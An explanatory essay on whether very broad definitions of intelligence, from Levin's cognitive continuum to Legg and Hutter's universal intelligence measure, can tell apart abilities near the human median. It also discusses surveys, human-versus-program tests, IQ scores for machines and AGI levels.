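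Some of the evidence comes from flatworms, which can regrow their heads. Scientific American describes an experiment in which Levin trained some worms to cross a rough patch in a dish to reach pieces of liver, and trained others in smooth dishes. He then cut off their heads and waited two weeks for the tails to grow new ones. When he put the regenerated worms in rough dishes, those trained in rough dishes learned to go for the food faster. They had apparently kept some memory of the training after losing their brains, so tissue outside the brain must have stored it. This result is more striking than the maze result because it involves learning.

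Levin proposes placing systems on the continuum by their "persuadability", the kind of method that changes their behaviour most efficiently. Changing what a mechanical clock does requires altering its parts, while a thermostat only needs a new setting. A dog responds to rewards, and a person may respond to a good reason. Experiments determine where a system belongs, whatever it is made of and whether it evolved or was designed. Levin accepts that the answer also depends on the observer, since someone who has never thought of training a flatworm will place it too low.

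More recently, Levin has tried to put numbers on the scale. *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0* (Chis-Ciure and Levin, 2025) takes the effort needed to solve a problem by random wandering, divides it by the effort the organism needs, and measures intelligence as the base-10 logarithm of the result. If random wandering takes 100,000 steps to reach food and a cell takes 100, the ratio is 1,000 and the cell scores 3. An animal that needs 10 steps scores 4.

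The score depends heavily on the problem, though. Suppose someone looks up a word in a dictionary by opening it in the middle, deciding which half contains the word, and repeating the procedure on that half. In a dictionary of 1,000 words, this takes about 10 looks, compared with 1,000 for opening it at random, which gives a score of 2. In a dictionary of a million words, it takes about 20 looks and the score is 4.7, even though the reader's skill is the same. Such a score can compare two organisms on one problem, but it is hard to interpret when the problems differ, and placing cells and people on one continuum means comparing very different problems.

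*Machine Psychometrics* (Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin, 2026) applies the continuum to AI systems and recommends a profile of separate measurements rather than a single score. These measurements include how well a system's confidence matches its accuracy and how easily users can talk it into errors.

### Does this stretch the word too far?

The philosopher John Searle thought McCarthy's claim was absurd. In a passage reprinted in Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024), he calls it his favourite exaggerated claim about computers. He recalls asking McCarthy in person what his thermostat believed, and McCarthy answering with the three beliefs.

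In his Chinese room argument, Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese and follows a rulebook for replying to Chinese symbols with other Chinese symbols. The replies might convince a Chinese speaker, but the person would not understand them. If Searle is right that following rules is never enough for understanding, a thermostat does not have even a small amount of belief, and adding more rules would not give it any. McCarthy conceded part of this. He wrote that there was no need to say the thermostat understood the concept "too cold", because the structure of the sentence "The room is too cold" belongs to our language and not to the thermostat's.

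A similar objection applies to the slime mould. If rhythms in a cell explain how it finds the shortest path, its success may seem to be a matter of physics rather than intelligence. Believers in a continuum can reasonably reply that physical processes presumably also explain how a person finds the way through a maze. A simple explanation can't by itself show that a system lacks intelligence, unless we are prepared to say that people lack it too once neuroscience can explain their behaviour.

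Levin also objects to putting quotation marks around "knows" in sentences about cells to show that the word isn't meant seriously. He points out that Isaac Newton used the same word for the force that makes objects fall and the force that acts on the moon. If Newton had used two words, he would have missed the connection between them.

Newton's unification succeeded because the same law gave correct predictions for falling objects and for the moon. It is fair to expect a broad use of "knows" or "intelligent" to lead likewise to discoveries that a narrower use would miss. The flatworm research arguably meets this standard, since a biologist who assumed that only brains remember would have had little reason to test a decapitated worm. Applying these words to thermostats does not meet it, as McCarthy more or less admitted. Broad definitions are therefore easier to defend as a way of finding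 research questions in biology than as an account of what people ordinarily mean by "intelligence".

### A survey of 303 researchers

A 2025 survey provides some evidence of what researchers mean by "intelligence". For *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues collected complete answers from 303 people who worked on language technology, machine learning, neuroscience, cognitive science and related subjects. They answered between November 2024 and January 2025, about two years after the release of ChatGPT. AI systems have improved greatly since then, so the survey's findings about them describe only opinion at that time.

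The researchers chose from a list of criteria for intelligence. About 86 percent chose generalisation, which the survey defined as successfully handling new types of data and situations. Adaptability, or making sense of new environments and tasks, was chosen by 83 percent, as was reasoning. People across fields and career stages mostly chose the same criteria. The agreement is a little less impressive than it looks, because generalisation and adaptability are close in meaning and people who chose one tended to choose the other. Only 55 percent chose achieving goals, which is central to many very broad definitions. Having a body was chosen by 23 percent, and Pothos and Widdows consider it an element of intelligence.

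Respondents also said which of several things they would call intelligent. Nearly all said yes to average human adults. Cats and ants both got more votes than any artificial system. Systems built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, got more votes than amoebas, self-driving cars, chess programs and older customer-service chatbots. Among the systems built on language models, agents, which carry out tasks on their own, got slightly fewer votes than chatbots.

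Respondents ticked the things they would call intelligent, so the order shows how many people ticked each one, not how intelligent they thought it was. Language models are just below ants because fewer people ticked them. Suppose everyone in a group thinks a cat is slightly intelligent, while a third think a chatbot is brilliant and the rest think it has no intelligence at all. The cat would get three times as many ticks as the chatbot, although nobody thought the cat was very intelligent.

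One respondent complained that "there is no threshold that separates 'intelligent' from 'unintelligent'", and others objected that intelligence is a spectrum. Højer and colleagues knew of this view but kept the questions simple, partly because some scientists think that different kinds of cognition do not form a hierarchy. Even the simple questions seem to have been hard. Another 86 people started the survey but did not finish it, and many of them stopped when the questions moved from their background to intelligence.

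About 71 percent of respondents disagreed that the language models of the time were intelligent, and 60 percent disagreed that future systems built on similar technology would be. Students and postdoctoral researchers were much more willing than senior researchers to call the existing systems intelligent. 56 percent of students and 48 percent of postdocs did so, while 77 percent of senior researchers disagreed. For each of the three most popular criteria for intelligence, more than half of all respondents thought the systems did not meet it, though these opinions could change as the systems improve. The sample was mostly academic and Western, and people interested in the subject were more likely to take part.

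These researchers broadly agreed on criteria but disagreed about which systems met them. None of the criteria specified a required amount, and 62 percent of respondents thought no existing test measures intelligence adequately.

### The universal intelligence formula

Legg and Hutter's formal measure of the ability to achieve goals is more precise about degrees of intelligence than any other very broad definition. It gives every possible agent a number. They could not use IQ scores, which compare a person with a group of other people, because they wanted an absolute measure that would work for a fly or a robot.

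Legg and Hutter define an agent as anything that receives information and chooses actions. An environment is any situation that responds to each action with an observation and a reward, and the agent's goal is to collect as much reward as it can. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, sees the result and wins a dollar for a correct guess. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess "one" every time, which wins half the games. If the coins strongly favour heads, an intelligent player will notice and start guessing "two". Almost any task, including chess and translation, can take this form as long as something determines the reward.

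The formula is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π stands for the agent, and Υ(π), pronounced "upsilon of pi", is the agent's universal intelligence. The letter μ stands for an environment, and Σ means adding up the results for every environment in the set E. This set contains every environment whose behaviour a computer program could describe, including those that involve chance, as long as the total reward available never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected reward in environment μ, meaning the average total it would collect over many fresh starts. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, defined as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.

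A program's length is a reasonable measure of complexity because regular things have short descriptions. A short program can print a trillion zeros by repeating one instruction. A program that prints a trillion random digits usually can't be much shorter than one that contains all the digits.

The remaining part of the formula, 2^(−K(μ)), is the weight of each environment. There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all count equally, and Legg and Hutter halve the weight for every extra bit of complexity. They justify this with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 will expect 10 next. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k = 1 to 4, but its next number is 58. On an intelligence test, 10 is the right answer, and the weights are meant to reward agents that make the same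 kind of choice.

To see how the sum works, suppose there are only three environments, with complexities of 3, 5 and 10 bits. Agent A has an expected reward of 0.5 in each, while agent B has an expected reward of 0.6 in the simplest, 0.5 in the next and 0 in the most complex.

| K | Weight | A's reward | A's weighted reward | B's reward | B's weighted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.1250 | 0.5 | 0.0625 | 0.6 | 0.0750 |
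| 5 | 0.0313 | 0.5 | 0.0156 | 0.5 | 0.0156 |
| 10 | 0.0010 | 0.5 | 0.0005 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | | 0.079 | | 0.091 |

Agent B ranks higher even though it fails completely in one environment, because its small advantage in the simplest environment counts about 26 times as much as agent A's large advantage in the most complex one. Even if agent A got a perfect score in the complex environment, its total would be only 0.079. *Measurements of collective machine intelligence* (2013) notes that the formula gives very high weight to the simplest problems.

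Even a very complex environment can be easy. It might give the maximum reward whatever the agent does, so an agent that never acted would do perfectly in it. Legg and Hutter accept this but still weight environments by complexity, because they want to give higher scores to agents that make good guesses about how their surroundings work.

They use the formula to rank some simple agents. A random agent ranks near the bottom because it can't exploit any pattern. The chess computer Deep Blue also scores very low, since chess is only one fairly complex environment and the machine is useless in others. A basic learner beats both. It keeps a table of which action has worked best after each observation and usually repeats that action, but occasionally picks one at random. It can't learn to alternate between two actions, however, because it doesn't remember what it did last. An agent with a longer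 memory can, so it ranks higher.

An agent that plans ahead ranks higher still. In another of Legg and Hutter's environments, the agent can rest at the bottom of a playground slide for a small reward, or climb for no reward and then slide down for a larger one. Over the first two turns, it earns about 0.05 in total by resting and 0.25 by climbing and sliding. An agent that considers only the next reward will tend to stay at the bottom.

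AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter designed to maximize expected reward over all these environments, is at the top of the ranking. *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) notes that the measure therefore covers everything from simple adaptive agents to superintelligent ones. People must fall in between, but nobody can calculate where. Legg and Hutter say that even for artificial agents only a little more complicated than the simple ones, it is usually hard to prove which of two scores higher.

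### Why nobody can calculate the score

One reason is that no program can compute K in every case. As *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) explains, this follows from the halting problem. To find the shortest program that produces a particular result, we could try running all the short ones. Some would finish and give the wrong result, and others would keep running. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell whether a program will ever finish, so we might never know whether one of the programs still running would eventually give the right result. We can often find a fairly short program, but we can't generally prove there isn't a shorter one.

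No cleverer method will work either, because assuming that one exists leads to a contradiction. Suppose a program of 10,000 bits could calculate K for any string of digits. With a few more instructions, it could search through all strings in order and print the first whose complexity is more than a million bits. A program of little more than 10,000 bits would then print a string that, by definition, no program shorter than a million bits can print.

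Because of this, the formula is a definition and not a usable test. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), by Legg and Joel Veness, says the formula is unsuitable for directly evaluating real agents and proposes an approximation. Other researchers have given the same test, based on related ideas, to people and a simple program.

### The choice of reference machine

A more basic problem is that the length of a program depends on the language it is written in. K therefore depends on the reference machine, the idealised computer that runs the programs. Legg and Hutter thought this hardly mattered. If a 100-bit translator lets one machine run programs written for another, switching to the first machine makes the shortest program for anything at most 100 bits longer. That makes almost no difference for a string with a complexity of a billion bits.

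But switching languages can greatly change the weights, because each bit of difference in complexity halves or doubles an environment's weight. Suppose a second language has a built-in command for the third environment in the example, so that the three complexities are 6, 8 and 2 bits instead of 3, 5 and 10. No complexity has changed by more than 8 bits, but the third environment's weight has risen from about 0.001 to 0.25. Agent A now scores 0.135 and agent B only 0.011, so the ranking reverses even though neither agent has changed.

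Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that the choice of reference machine, which sets the weight of each environment, can skew intelligence scores without limit. In one type of environment, an agent gets the full reward forever if it does nothing on its first turn, and no reward ever again if it does anything else. Some reference machine gives such an environment 99.9 percent of the total weight. Measured with that machine, every agent that begins by doing nothing scores above 0.999, and every other agent scores below 0.001.

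They also proved that for any behaviour a computer can carry out, including doing nothing, there is a reference machine that gives it a score as close to the maximum as we like. AIXI is by definition the most intelligent agent when the same machine is used to define it and to score it, but it can score close to the minimum on a different machine. Leike and Hutter conclude that intelligence, on Hutter's own measure, is "entirely subjective".

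One objection is that nobody would choose such unnatural machines. Leike and Hutter agree that they are unnatural, and their proof doesn't show that ordinary programming languages would disagree about whether a cat is more intelligent than a thermostat. But it is hard to say what makes a machine natural. We could require easy translation between the chosen machine and a standard one, but then we would have to choose the standard. Requiring a short translator also gives limited protection. Leike and Hutter can make a chosen behaviour score within a thousandth of the maximum by using a machine that needs only 10 extra bits to run the standard machine's programs. For simple behaviour such as doing nothing, the translator in the other direction can be fairly short as well.

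The physicist Markus Müller tried to derive a standard instead of choosing one. In his scheme, machines simulate one another at random, with short translators more likely than long ones, and the most natural machines would be those that turn up most often in the long run. The calculation never converges, so it does not single out any machine.

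## Why a very wide definition says little about abilities near the human median

Suppose everyone agreed on a reference machine, so that the universal measure gave each agent a single score. Someone who needed a letter translated from English into Czech still could not use two people's scores to decide which of them to ask. This problem would remain even if a program could compute the scores, and it also affects very wide definitions that contain no mathematics.

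A definition is useful for a purpose only if it separates the cases that someone needs to tell apart. To find out whether a program translates about as well as an ordinary adult, someone has to compare its translations with those of bilingual adults a little above and below the median. A very wide definition either counts the program and all these adults as intelligent or puts them at nearly the same point on a scale, so nobody can use it to find out whether the program has reached the human median.

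Whether a wide definition can distinguish between abilities near the human median depends on whether people use it to sort things into classes or to measure them, a distinction that Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, takes from Carnap. Chen's main example of a definition too broad for sorting is intelligence as adaptation to the environment, which counts bacteria as intelligent. Requiring success in varied environments hardly helps, since some viruses infect several species, tardigrades survive both freezing and high pressure, and jumping spiders change how they hunt to suit their prey. Experts still like such definitions. Chen cites a 2018 survey by Monett and Lewis in which 56 percent of respondents agreed with one of them, more than agreed with any of the other eight definitions.

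Some biologists would call a bacterium intelligent, and the argument holds even if they are right. A definition wide enough to include bacteria also includes every bilingual adult, so it doesn't help us judge which of two bilingual adults is more intelligent.

A more technical proposal has the same problem. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) divides the logarithm of the number of independent outputs a system can produce by the length of the system's full description. A table of all the products of numbers up to 100 takes about 70,000 bits, while the multiplication method taught in schools takes about 800 bits and works for numbers of any length. As the numbers get longer, the table has to grow but the method's description stays the same, so the method's ratio keeps growing. Choi says that a system "knows" a subject when its ratio grows without limit in this way. By that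 standard, an addition algorithm, a chess engine, a language model and a human brain all belong to the same class. Two bilingual neighbours would presumably belong to it too, even if one translated better than the other.

The ratio doesn't put them in a more useful order. A single logic gate, which combines two bits into one, scores 0.25. The school method scores about 0.08 for ten-digit numbers, and a brain scores very low in any one subject because its description is something like 10¹⁴ bits long. Choi accepts this as a drawback of breadth and relies on how the ratio grows rather than on its size.

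### A gap of 7.6 IQ points

IQ scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. The 40th and 60th percentiles are 0.253 standard deviations below and above the mean, at scores of about 96.2 and 103.8. A fifth of the population falls within this range of about 7.6 points.

A scale of intelligence could run from bacteria at 0 to the most intelligent people at 1,000. Nobody knows how much of this scale people would occupy, because IQ points compare people only with each other. If everyone with an IQ between 55 and 145, which is nearly everyone, fit into the top 10 units, the gap between the 40th and 60th percentiles would be 0.84 of a unit, less than a thousandth of the scale. A biologist who could place any organism to within 10 units would be doing extremely well, but still couldn't tell a person at the 40th percentile from one at the 60th.

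A wide scale can still be useful for measuring small differences. Temperature runs from near absolute zero to about 15 million degrees at the centre of the Sun, and a cheap thermometer can still detect a fever of one or two degrees. Choi compares intelligence with temperature, as something every physical system has to some degree.

But temperature has two advantages over intelligence. Thermometers are accurate in the small range that doctors care about, and nobody disputes which of two bodies is hotter, because heat flows from the hotter one to the cooler one whatever they are made of. No instrument measures intelligence in both bacteria and people. Intelligence also has no single order, since the person who translates better may be worse at planning a journey. Using a very wide definition near the human median therefore requires the equivalent of a good thermometer. The universal measure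 looks like the best candidate, because its scores can differ by any amount, however small. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* lists this as an advantage over pass/fail tests.

### Sixty bits

In the universal measure, an environment whose shortest description takes 60 bits has a weight of 2⁻⁶⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁸. The maximum reward is 1, so going from complete failure to complete success there raises an agent's score by about 10⁻¹⁸. An environment of 5 bits has a weight of 1/32, so raising the reward there from 0.50 to 0.51 adds 0.01/32, or about 0.0003, to the score. That is about 360 trillion times the gain from complete success in the 60-bit environment.

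Sixty bits is also very short. Ordinary text uses 8 bits per letter, so 60 bits is not quite enough to store the word "bacteria". The shortest description of a task that involves translating English into Czech has to specify a good deal about both languages, so it is presumably much longer. At 1,000 bits, the task's weight would be about 10⁻³⁰¹. The task would then add almost nothing to the difference in overall score between an adult who speaks fluent Czech and one who speaks none, and a slight difference in how they played some simple guessing game would decide which ranked higher.

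*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects more generally that an agent's score depends almost completely on how it does in environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, even though almost all environments are more complex than that.

The complaint about 100 bits is weaker than it looks, because an ability covers many environments. A good translator can deal with letters, recipes and contracts, and may earn a little credit for each. The number of possible programs doubles with every extra bit, so complex environments can have considerable combined weight although each has almost none. To make up for that gain of 0.01 in a 5-bit environment, an agent would have to succeed instead of fail in 360 trillion 60-bit environments, but there are more than 10¹⁸ different strings of 60 bits.

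The reply works much less well for one particular ability, because all the environments that require it share part of their description. Every environment that tests translation from English into Czech, for example, must specify how the two languages correspond. Suppose, generously, that this takes 60 bits. Two environments that each add one bit have weights of 2⁻⁶¹, which add up to 2⁻⁶⁰. Four environments that each add two bits also add up to 2⁻⁶⁰. Dividing translation into more tasks splits the weight without increasing it, so the whole ability can weigh at most roughly as much as the common part. If the common part takes 1,000 bits, translation as a whole weighs about 10⁻³⁰¹.

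Among people, good translators may well tend to be quick learners, and quick learning may well raise scores in simple environments. A person's score would then be evidence about their ability to translate, but only through a correlation between human abilities, which can't be assumed to hold for a program. Ordinary adults might also do about equally well in very simple environments, apart from lapses of attention, though this would have to be tested.

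### Twenty people and Q-learning

In *Comparing humans and AI agents*, Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011) gave people and a program the same test, based on the idea of universal intelligence. The program used Q-learning, a standard method that learns by trial and error which action earns the most reward in each situation. The 20 people were doctoral students, researchers and teachers from a university department, aged 20 to 50.

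The people saw a row of coloured squares on a screen and moved from one to another by clicking. Two other figures, Good and Evil, moved around the same squares in repeating patterns. Good left positive rewards on the squares it visited and Evil left negative ones, on a scale from −1 to 1. To do well, a player had to work out which figure was which, learn the pattern and reach the right squares in time. The researchers used neutral symbols for the figures, since a skull for Evil would have given people a hint that was useless to the program. A player who moved at random could expect an average reward of 0.

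The test consisted of seven exercises. The smallest had three squares and allowed 20 moves, and the largest had nine squares and allowed 80. Together they allowed 350 moves, which took a person about 20 minutes. The researchers generated 20 versions of the test and gave each version to a different person and to Q-learning.

Q-learning earned an average reward of 0.259 and the people earned 0.237. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.506). If the two were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this big about half the time. This doesn't prove they were equal. A rough calculation from the published figures gives a 95 percent range for the true difference from about 0.05 in favour of the people to 0.09 in favour of the program. So the people might have been slightly better, but a large human advantage on this test is unlikely.

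The number of squares had no significant effect on the scores either, but the complexity of the patterns did. The researchers estimated complexity by compressing each pattern and measuring the length of the result. People and Q-learning both tended to earn lower rewards on more complex patterns, with correlations of −0.26 and −0.44 respectively. This matches the theory's prediction of which exercises would be harder, so the exercises were not just noise.

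Insa-Cabrera and colleagues took the result as evidence that something was wrong with the test, not that Q-learning was as intelligent as a university lecturer. They did not consider Q-learning very intelligent at all. They thought a test could work for people and for machines separately and still be useless for putting both on one scale. They mostly blamed the way universal tests choose environments. It favours very simple patterns and, in their view, rules out rich interaction even in complex environments. They wanted more environments in which players build on what they already know and deal with others who react to them. *Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests* (2011), a longer report in Spanish, describes how anyone who draws environments at random according to the universal weights will keep getting the same simple ones and has to discard the repeats.

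This reading is sensible, but it relies on what the researchers already thought of Q-learning before the test. When a new scale rates lecturers level with a short program, most people will doubt the scale rather than change their opinion of lecturers. They are then really judging by that opinion, which comes from everything else we know about people and programs.

There are also several reasons not to make too much of the numbers. The researchers tuned Q-learning for this kind of task by trying 400 combinations of its two settings, with 1,000 practice sessions for each. They could not erase people's memories between exercises. Good and Evil followed their patterns whatever the player did, and players could see everything on the board, so the environments were much simpler than the theory allows. The researchers thought most of these choices helped the program. They also accepted that 20 people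 might be too few. Longer exercises would not necessarily have favoured people, though, because Q-learning improves with many repetitions and the participants found some complex patterns very difficult.

The experiment also did not test the universal formula directly, because the averages counted all seven exercises equally instead of using the formula's extreme weights. Even with equal weights, the people did no better than the program.

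None of the participants was chosen to represent the human median, and the test may also depend too much on luck to separate ordinary adults. Q-learning was the same program in all 20 tests, but its scores still had a standard deviation of 0.122, compared with 0.150 for the people. If luck affected people's scores as much as the program's, it would account for about two-thirds of the variance among them. A 20-minute test with that much luck could hardly show which of two similar adults was better, even at following Good and avoiding Evil.

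### A 960-line program that took IQ tests

A narrower test doesn't necessarily solve the problem. IQ tests separate adults from each other well, but they may not separate adults from programs. In *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012) describe a 2003 program that scored above the human average of 100 on some IQ tests. The program, an undergraduate project, had about 960 lines of code and a list of 25,143 words. It was good at continuing series of numbers or letters and at finding a prefix or suffix to complete several words, but it could do nothing else. For the kinds of question it couldn't handle, it received the score expected from guessing.

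Dowe and Hernández-Orallo think the trouble is that psychologists have spent more than a century refining IQ tests for people. The tests leave out abilities that nearly everyone has, because those abilities wouldn't help distinguish one person from another. A machine may lack any of them. Machines also have no natural population from which to calculate an average, and it is easy to write a program that fails the easy questions and gets the hard ones right.

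Their conclusion is the best practical defence of universal tests. If we know nothing about what we are testing, we need a test that works for people, animals, machines and groups, even if it may be less precise. If we do know, they recommend a more specialised test. Someone comparing a translation program with bilingual adults already knows what the candidates are and which ability to test, and so has no reason to accept the loss of precision.

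### Choosing the environments

Supporters of wide definitions can also answer that a tester could keep the general framework but use only the environments that matter. Several researchers have described ways to do this.

José Hernández-Orallo helped to devise the C-test in the 1990s. It asks people to complete series such as a, d, g, j, where the next letter is m, and gives each series a complexity based on the shortest program that would generate it. The designers used complexities from 7 to 14, because easier series looked trivial to them and harder ones were very challenging. Within that range, people's results correlated strongly with their IQ scores, so a test built on the mathematics of program length can distinguish between people. But the designers chose the range from their rough knowledge of what people find easy and hard, not from the mathematics. The test also didn't help with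 machines, since the undergraduate program did slightly better than people on it as well.

*Intelligence via ultrafilters* replaces the weighted sum with an election, in which each environment votes for whichever agent earns more reward in it. If the only environments are chess games against a list of chess programs, with a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the election compares how well agents play chess. The paper acknowledges that Elo ratings, the points system chess players already use, are "infinitely more practical".

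*Tests of Machine Intelligence* suggests another method, which is to measure an environment's complexity relative to some existing knowledge of the world. If a tester supplies an English–Czech dictionary and a grammar as that knowledge, the program that describes a translation task has to contain only what they leave out. If this shortens the program from 1,000 bits to 10, the task's weight rises from about 10⁻³⁰¹ to about 0.001, and translation begins to affect the score. A tester who supplied a book of chess openings instead would rank the same people differently.

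Even adaptation can be made precise in this way. Chen imagines training a person and an AI system to recognise faces in Japan, then testing both on faces in the United States, the Netherlands and Kenya. One could then say quite precisely which adapted better, though only to those faces and that task.

Leike and Hutter proved that every policy, meaning every way of behaving, is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments: no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. For example, a good translator does worse than someone who never answers in an environment that rewards silence. A definition that includes every computable environment can therefore rank the translator higher only if it also specifies how much each environment counts.

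The tester's choices of letters, judges and people for comparison separate good translators from bad ones. The wide definition provides a vocabulary of agents, environments and rewards, but a tester could make the same choices without it, as the organisers of translation contests do.

### What wide definitions do well

Wide definitions can still be useful for other purposes. A mathematician may want to prove something about all agents without needing to know which of two is better at a particular language. For example, *Intelligence via ultrafilters* considers teams of two agents in which one member plays if the first number the team receives is even, and the other plays if it is odd. The paper proves that if each member of one team outranks the corresponding member of another, the first team outranks the second. Results like this need a definition that also covers agents nobody has built.

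Choi's definition is similarly useful for the question that prompted it, about Searle's Chinese room. Someone could ask the room to do infinitely many sums in Chinese, and a finite rulebook can't list all the answers, so it must contain a method for working them out. Even for conversations of 100 words, using a vocabulary of 10,000, Choi calculates that a machine with a stored reply for every possible conversation would need 10⁴⁰⁰ entries. The observable universe has about 10⁸⁰ atoms. The difference between a table and a method is enormous, and the definition clearly distinguishes them. Searle could still say that a method for doing sums needn't involve understanding them.

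Wide definitions also work reasonably well for comparing agents whose abilities are far apart. Under the universal measure, an agent that learns scores higher than one that acts at random, as it should. Comparing a slime mould with a dog, or a dog with a person, doesn't require much precision.

Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, raised a more basic objection in *Intelligence*, a section of *The Society of Mind* (1986). He imagines a critic who asks how we can be sure that plants, stones and streams are not intelligent in ways we haven't thought of. Minsky replies that one word should cover different things only if they are alike in some important way. He doubts that a plant or a stream is much good at the kinds of problems that people think require intelligence.

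The critic then points out that coral animals build on a larger scale than the people who built the pyramids. Minsky answers that coral animals, birds and beavers use solutions that evolution found over a very long time, and never worked out how to solve their problems themselves. He doesn't count evolution itself as intelligent, because people also use the word for speed and efficiency, and evolution is extremely slow.

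Supporters of wide definitions can meet Minsky's condition. Bacteria, dogs and people all act in ways that help them reach certain states and avoid others, and biologists may have good reasons to study that similarity. But a word for what bacteria and people have in common is poorly suited to describing how two people differ. Minsky's preferred meaning, the ability to solve hard problems, is closer to ordinary usage, though it needs a standard for what counts as hard. Building a reef is hard for a person but routine for coral, and translating a letter into Czech is hard for some people and easy for others.

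### Driving towards the Bay Area

A concept can also become less useful as the things it describes get closer. Helen Toner (2026), in *The term AGI is almost useless*, calls AGI a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. When people started using the term in the early 2000s, every AI system could do only one narrow thing, such as filtering spam, so a name for something much more general was useful. The differences between definitions hardly mattered because no system came near meeting any of them. Toner thinks today's best systems are inside the cloud, satisfying some definitions and falling well short of others, so two people who use the term may mean quite different things.

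In a 2026 post, Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher who only partly agrees with Toner, compared the situation to driving to the Bay Area. "The Bay Area" is a good enough destination for a driver leaving Chicago, because San Francisco, Oakland and San Jose are all in roughly the same direction and the driver doesn't have to choose between them for a couple of thousand miles. On reaching Oakland, the driver needs an address, because "the Bay Area" is still accurate but too broad to help with the next turn.

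A definition of intelligence that includes bacteria is much wider than the idea of AGI, and it gives even less guidance about abilities near the human median. "Achieves goals in many environments" is some help to someone who starts with a thermostat and wants to build something cleverer, but it gives almost no direction to someone whose program already translates about as well as an ordinary person.

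An earlier post, *Disagreement on AGI suggests it's near* (2025), used a trip to New York in the same way. Friends can agree to go there without discussing which theatre or which seats, but "Let's go to New York!" is no use to people already in Times Square. The post infers that AGI must be close because people disagree so widely about whether it has arrived. That inference goes too far, because distance from a goal can hide disagreement about it, but disagreement also has other causes. The psychologists of 1921 couldn't agree about intelligence even though no machine was close to human level.

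The comparison with driving also makes the problem look easier than it is, because a car reaches a place all at once, while a program's abilities reach a given level at different times. Toner points out that the various definitions of AGI might have been met at about the same time if AI had progressed smoothly from the level of a mouse to that of a chimpanzee and then a person. Progress has been much more uneven, so a long time may pass between a program meeting one definition and meeting the next.

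## Which people, which tasks and which weights define human level

Anyone testing whether a program has reached human level has to decide which people to compare it with, which tasks to set and how much each task should count. Using an IQ test seems to avoid these decisions, since the test comes with questions and scoring rules, and the average person scores 100.

### What a program's IQ would mean

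An IQ score shows where a person ranks among people of their own age. Before a test goes on sale, the publisher gives it to a large sample of people of each age, and anyone who takes it later is compared with the sample for their age. Suppose a test has 60 questions, and eight-year-olds get 24 right on average while twenty-year-olds get 42, with a standard deviation of 6 in both groups. An eight-year-old who gets 30 right is one standard deviation above average and has an IQ of 115, while a twenty-year-old who gets 30 right is two below and has an IQ of 70.

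A program that gets 30 questions right on an IQ test could receive different scores depending on the age group it is compared with, because it has no age group of its own. Testers usually compare programs with adults, which is sensible, but the test doesn't require it. An IQ of 100 also doesn't represent a fixed amount of ability. Average performance rose in many countries during much of the twentieth century, so publishers occasionally test new samples and reset the scale. The same answers can receive a lower IQ after the reset.

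The IQ scale also can't rank performance above that of everyone in the sample it is based on. In a sample of 2,000 adults, only about one person will score above 149. If a program answers every question correctly in a few seconds, there is nobody left to compare it with, so a score of 200 would not reflect a ranking against actual people.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, note that language models already score above the human average on IQ tests. They think these scores obviously don't establish human-level general intelligence, because skill at such puzzles correlates with other abilities only in humans, if at all.

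Even a model's score on the puzzles depends on how the tester presents them. In Raven's Progressive Matrices, people look at a pattern of shapes with one piece missing and choose the piece that completes it. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) reported that AI models did worse than most people when they saw the pictures. When the top models got the same problems as written descriptions, they scored 15 to 40 points better and beat most people. Khoja and Hiscott concluded that the models had trouble with seeing, not with reasoning. That seems likely, but the tester must still decide which result to count as the model's score.

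Scores on tests made for people may also be a poor guide to how language models behave. In a comparison described in *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026), researchers ranked models by their scores on such psychological tests. This ranking did not match the models' ranking by behaviour on related practical tasks, and for sexism and racism the two ran in opposite directions.

We could rank programs among other programs instead. In 2024 the psychologists David Ilić and Gilles Gignac analysed the results of 591 language models on 12 tests. But *When benchmark inferences do not compose* calls these models only "nominally distinct", and a company can shift the average of such a group by releasing ten slight variations of one model. A program with an IQ of 100 on this scale would be typical of released programs, but we would not know how it compared with a person.

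### One translation program, three percentiles

Suppose a town has 1,000 adults. Forty speak both English and Czech, and four of those work as translators. A program translates better than 30 of the bilingual adults, but worse than all four translators. It also beats the other 960 adults, who can't translate.

The program's rank also decides its level on Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI", the 2023 scale from Morris and colleagues. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* lists its six levels as No AI, Emerging, Competent, Expert, Virtuoso and Superhuman. Competent, Expert and Virtuoso start at the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles. The scale specifies skilled adults, but other groups would put the translation program at other levels:

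| Comparison group | Size | People the program beats | Percentile | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 1,000 | 990 | 99th | Virtuoso |
| Bilingual adults | 40 | 30 | 75th | Competent |
| Professional translators | 4 | 0 | 0 | Emerging |

The word "skilled" rightly rules out all adults as the comparison group, and it most naturally suggests bilingual adults. A publisher who needs a novel translated will care more about the comparison with professional translators. The choice of group would matter much less for an ability that nearly every adult has, such as following a conversation.

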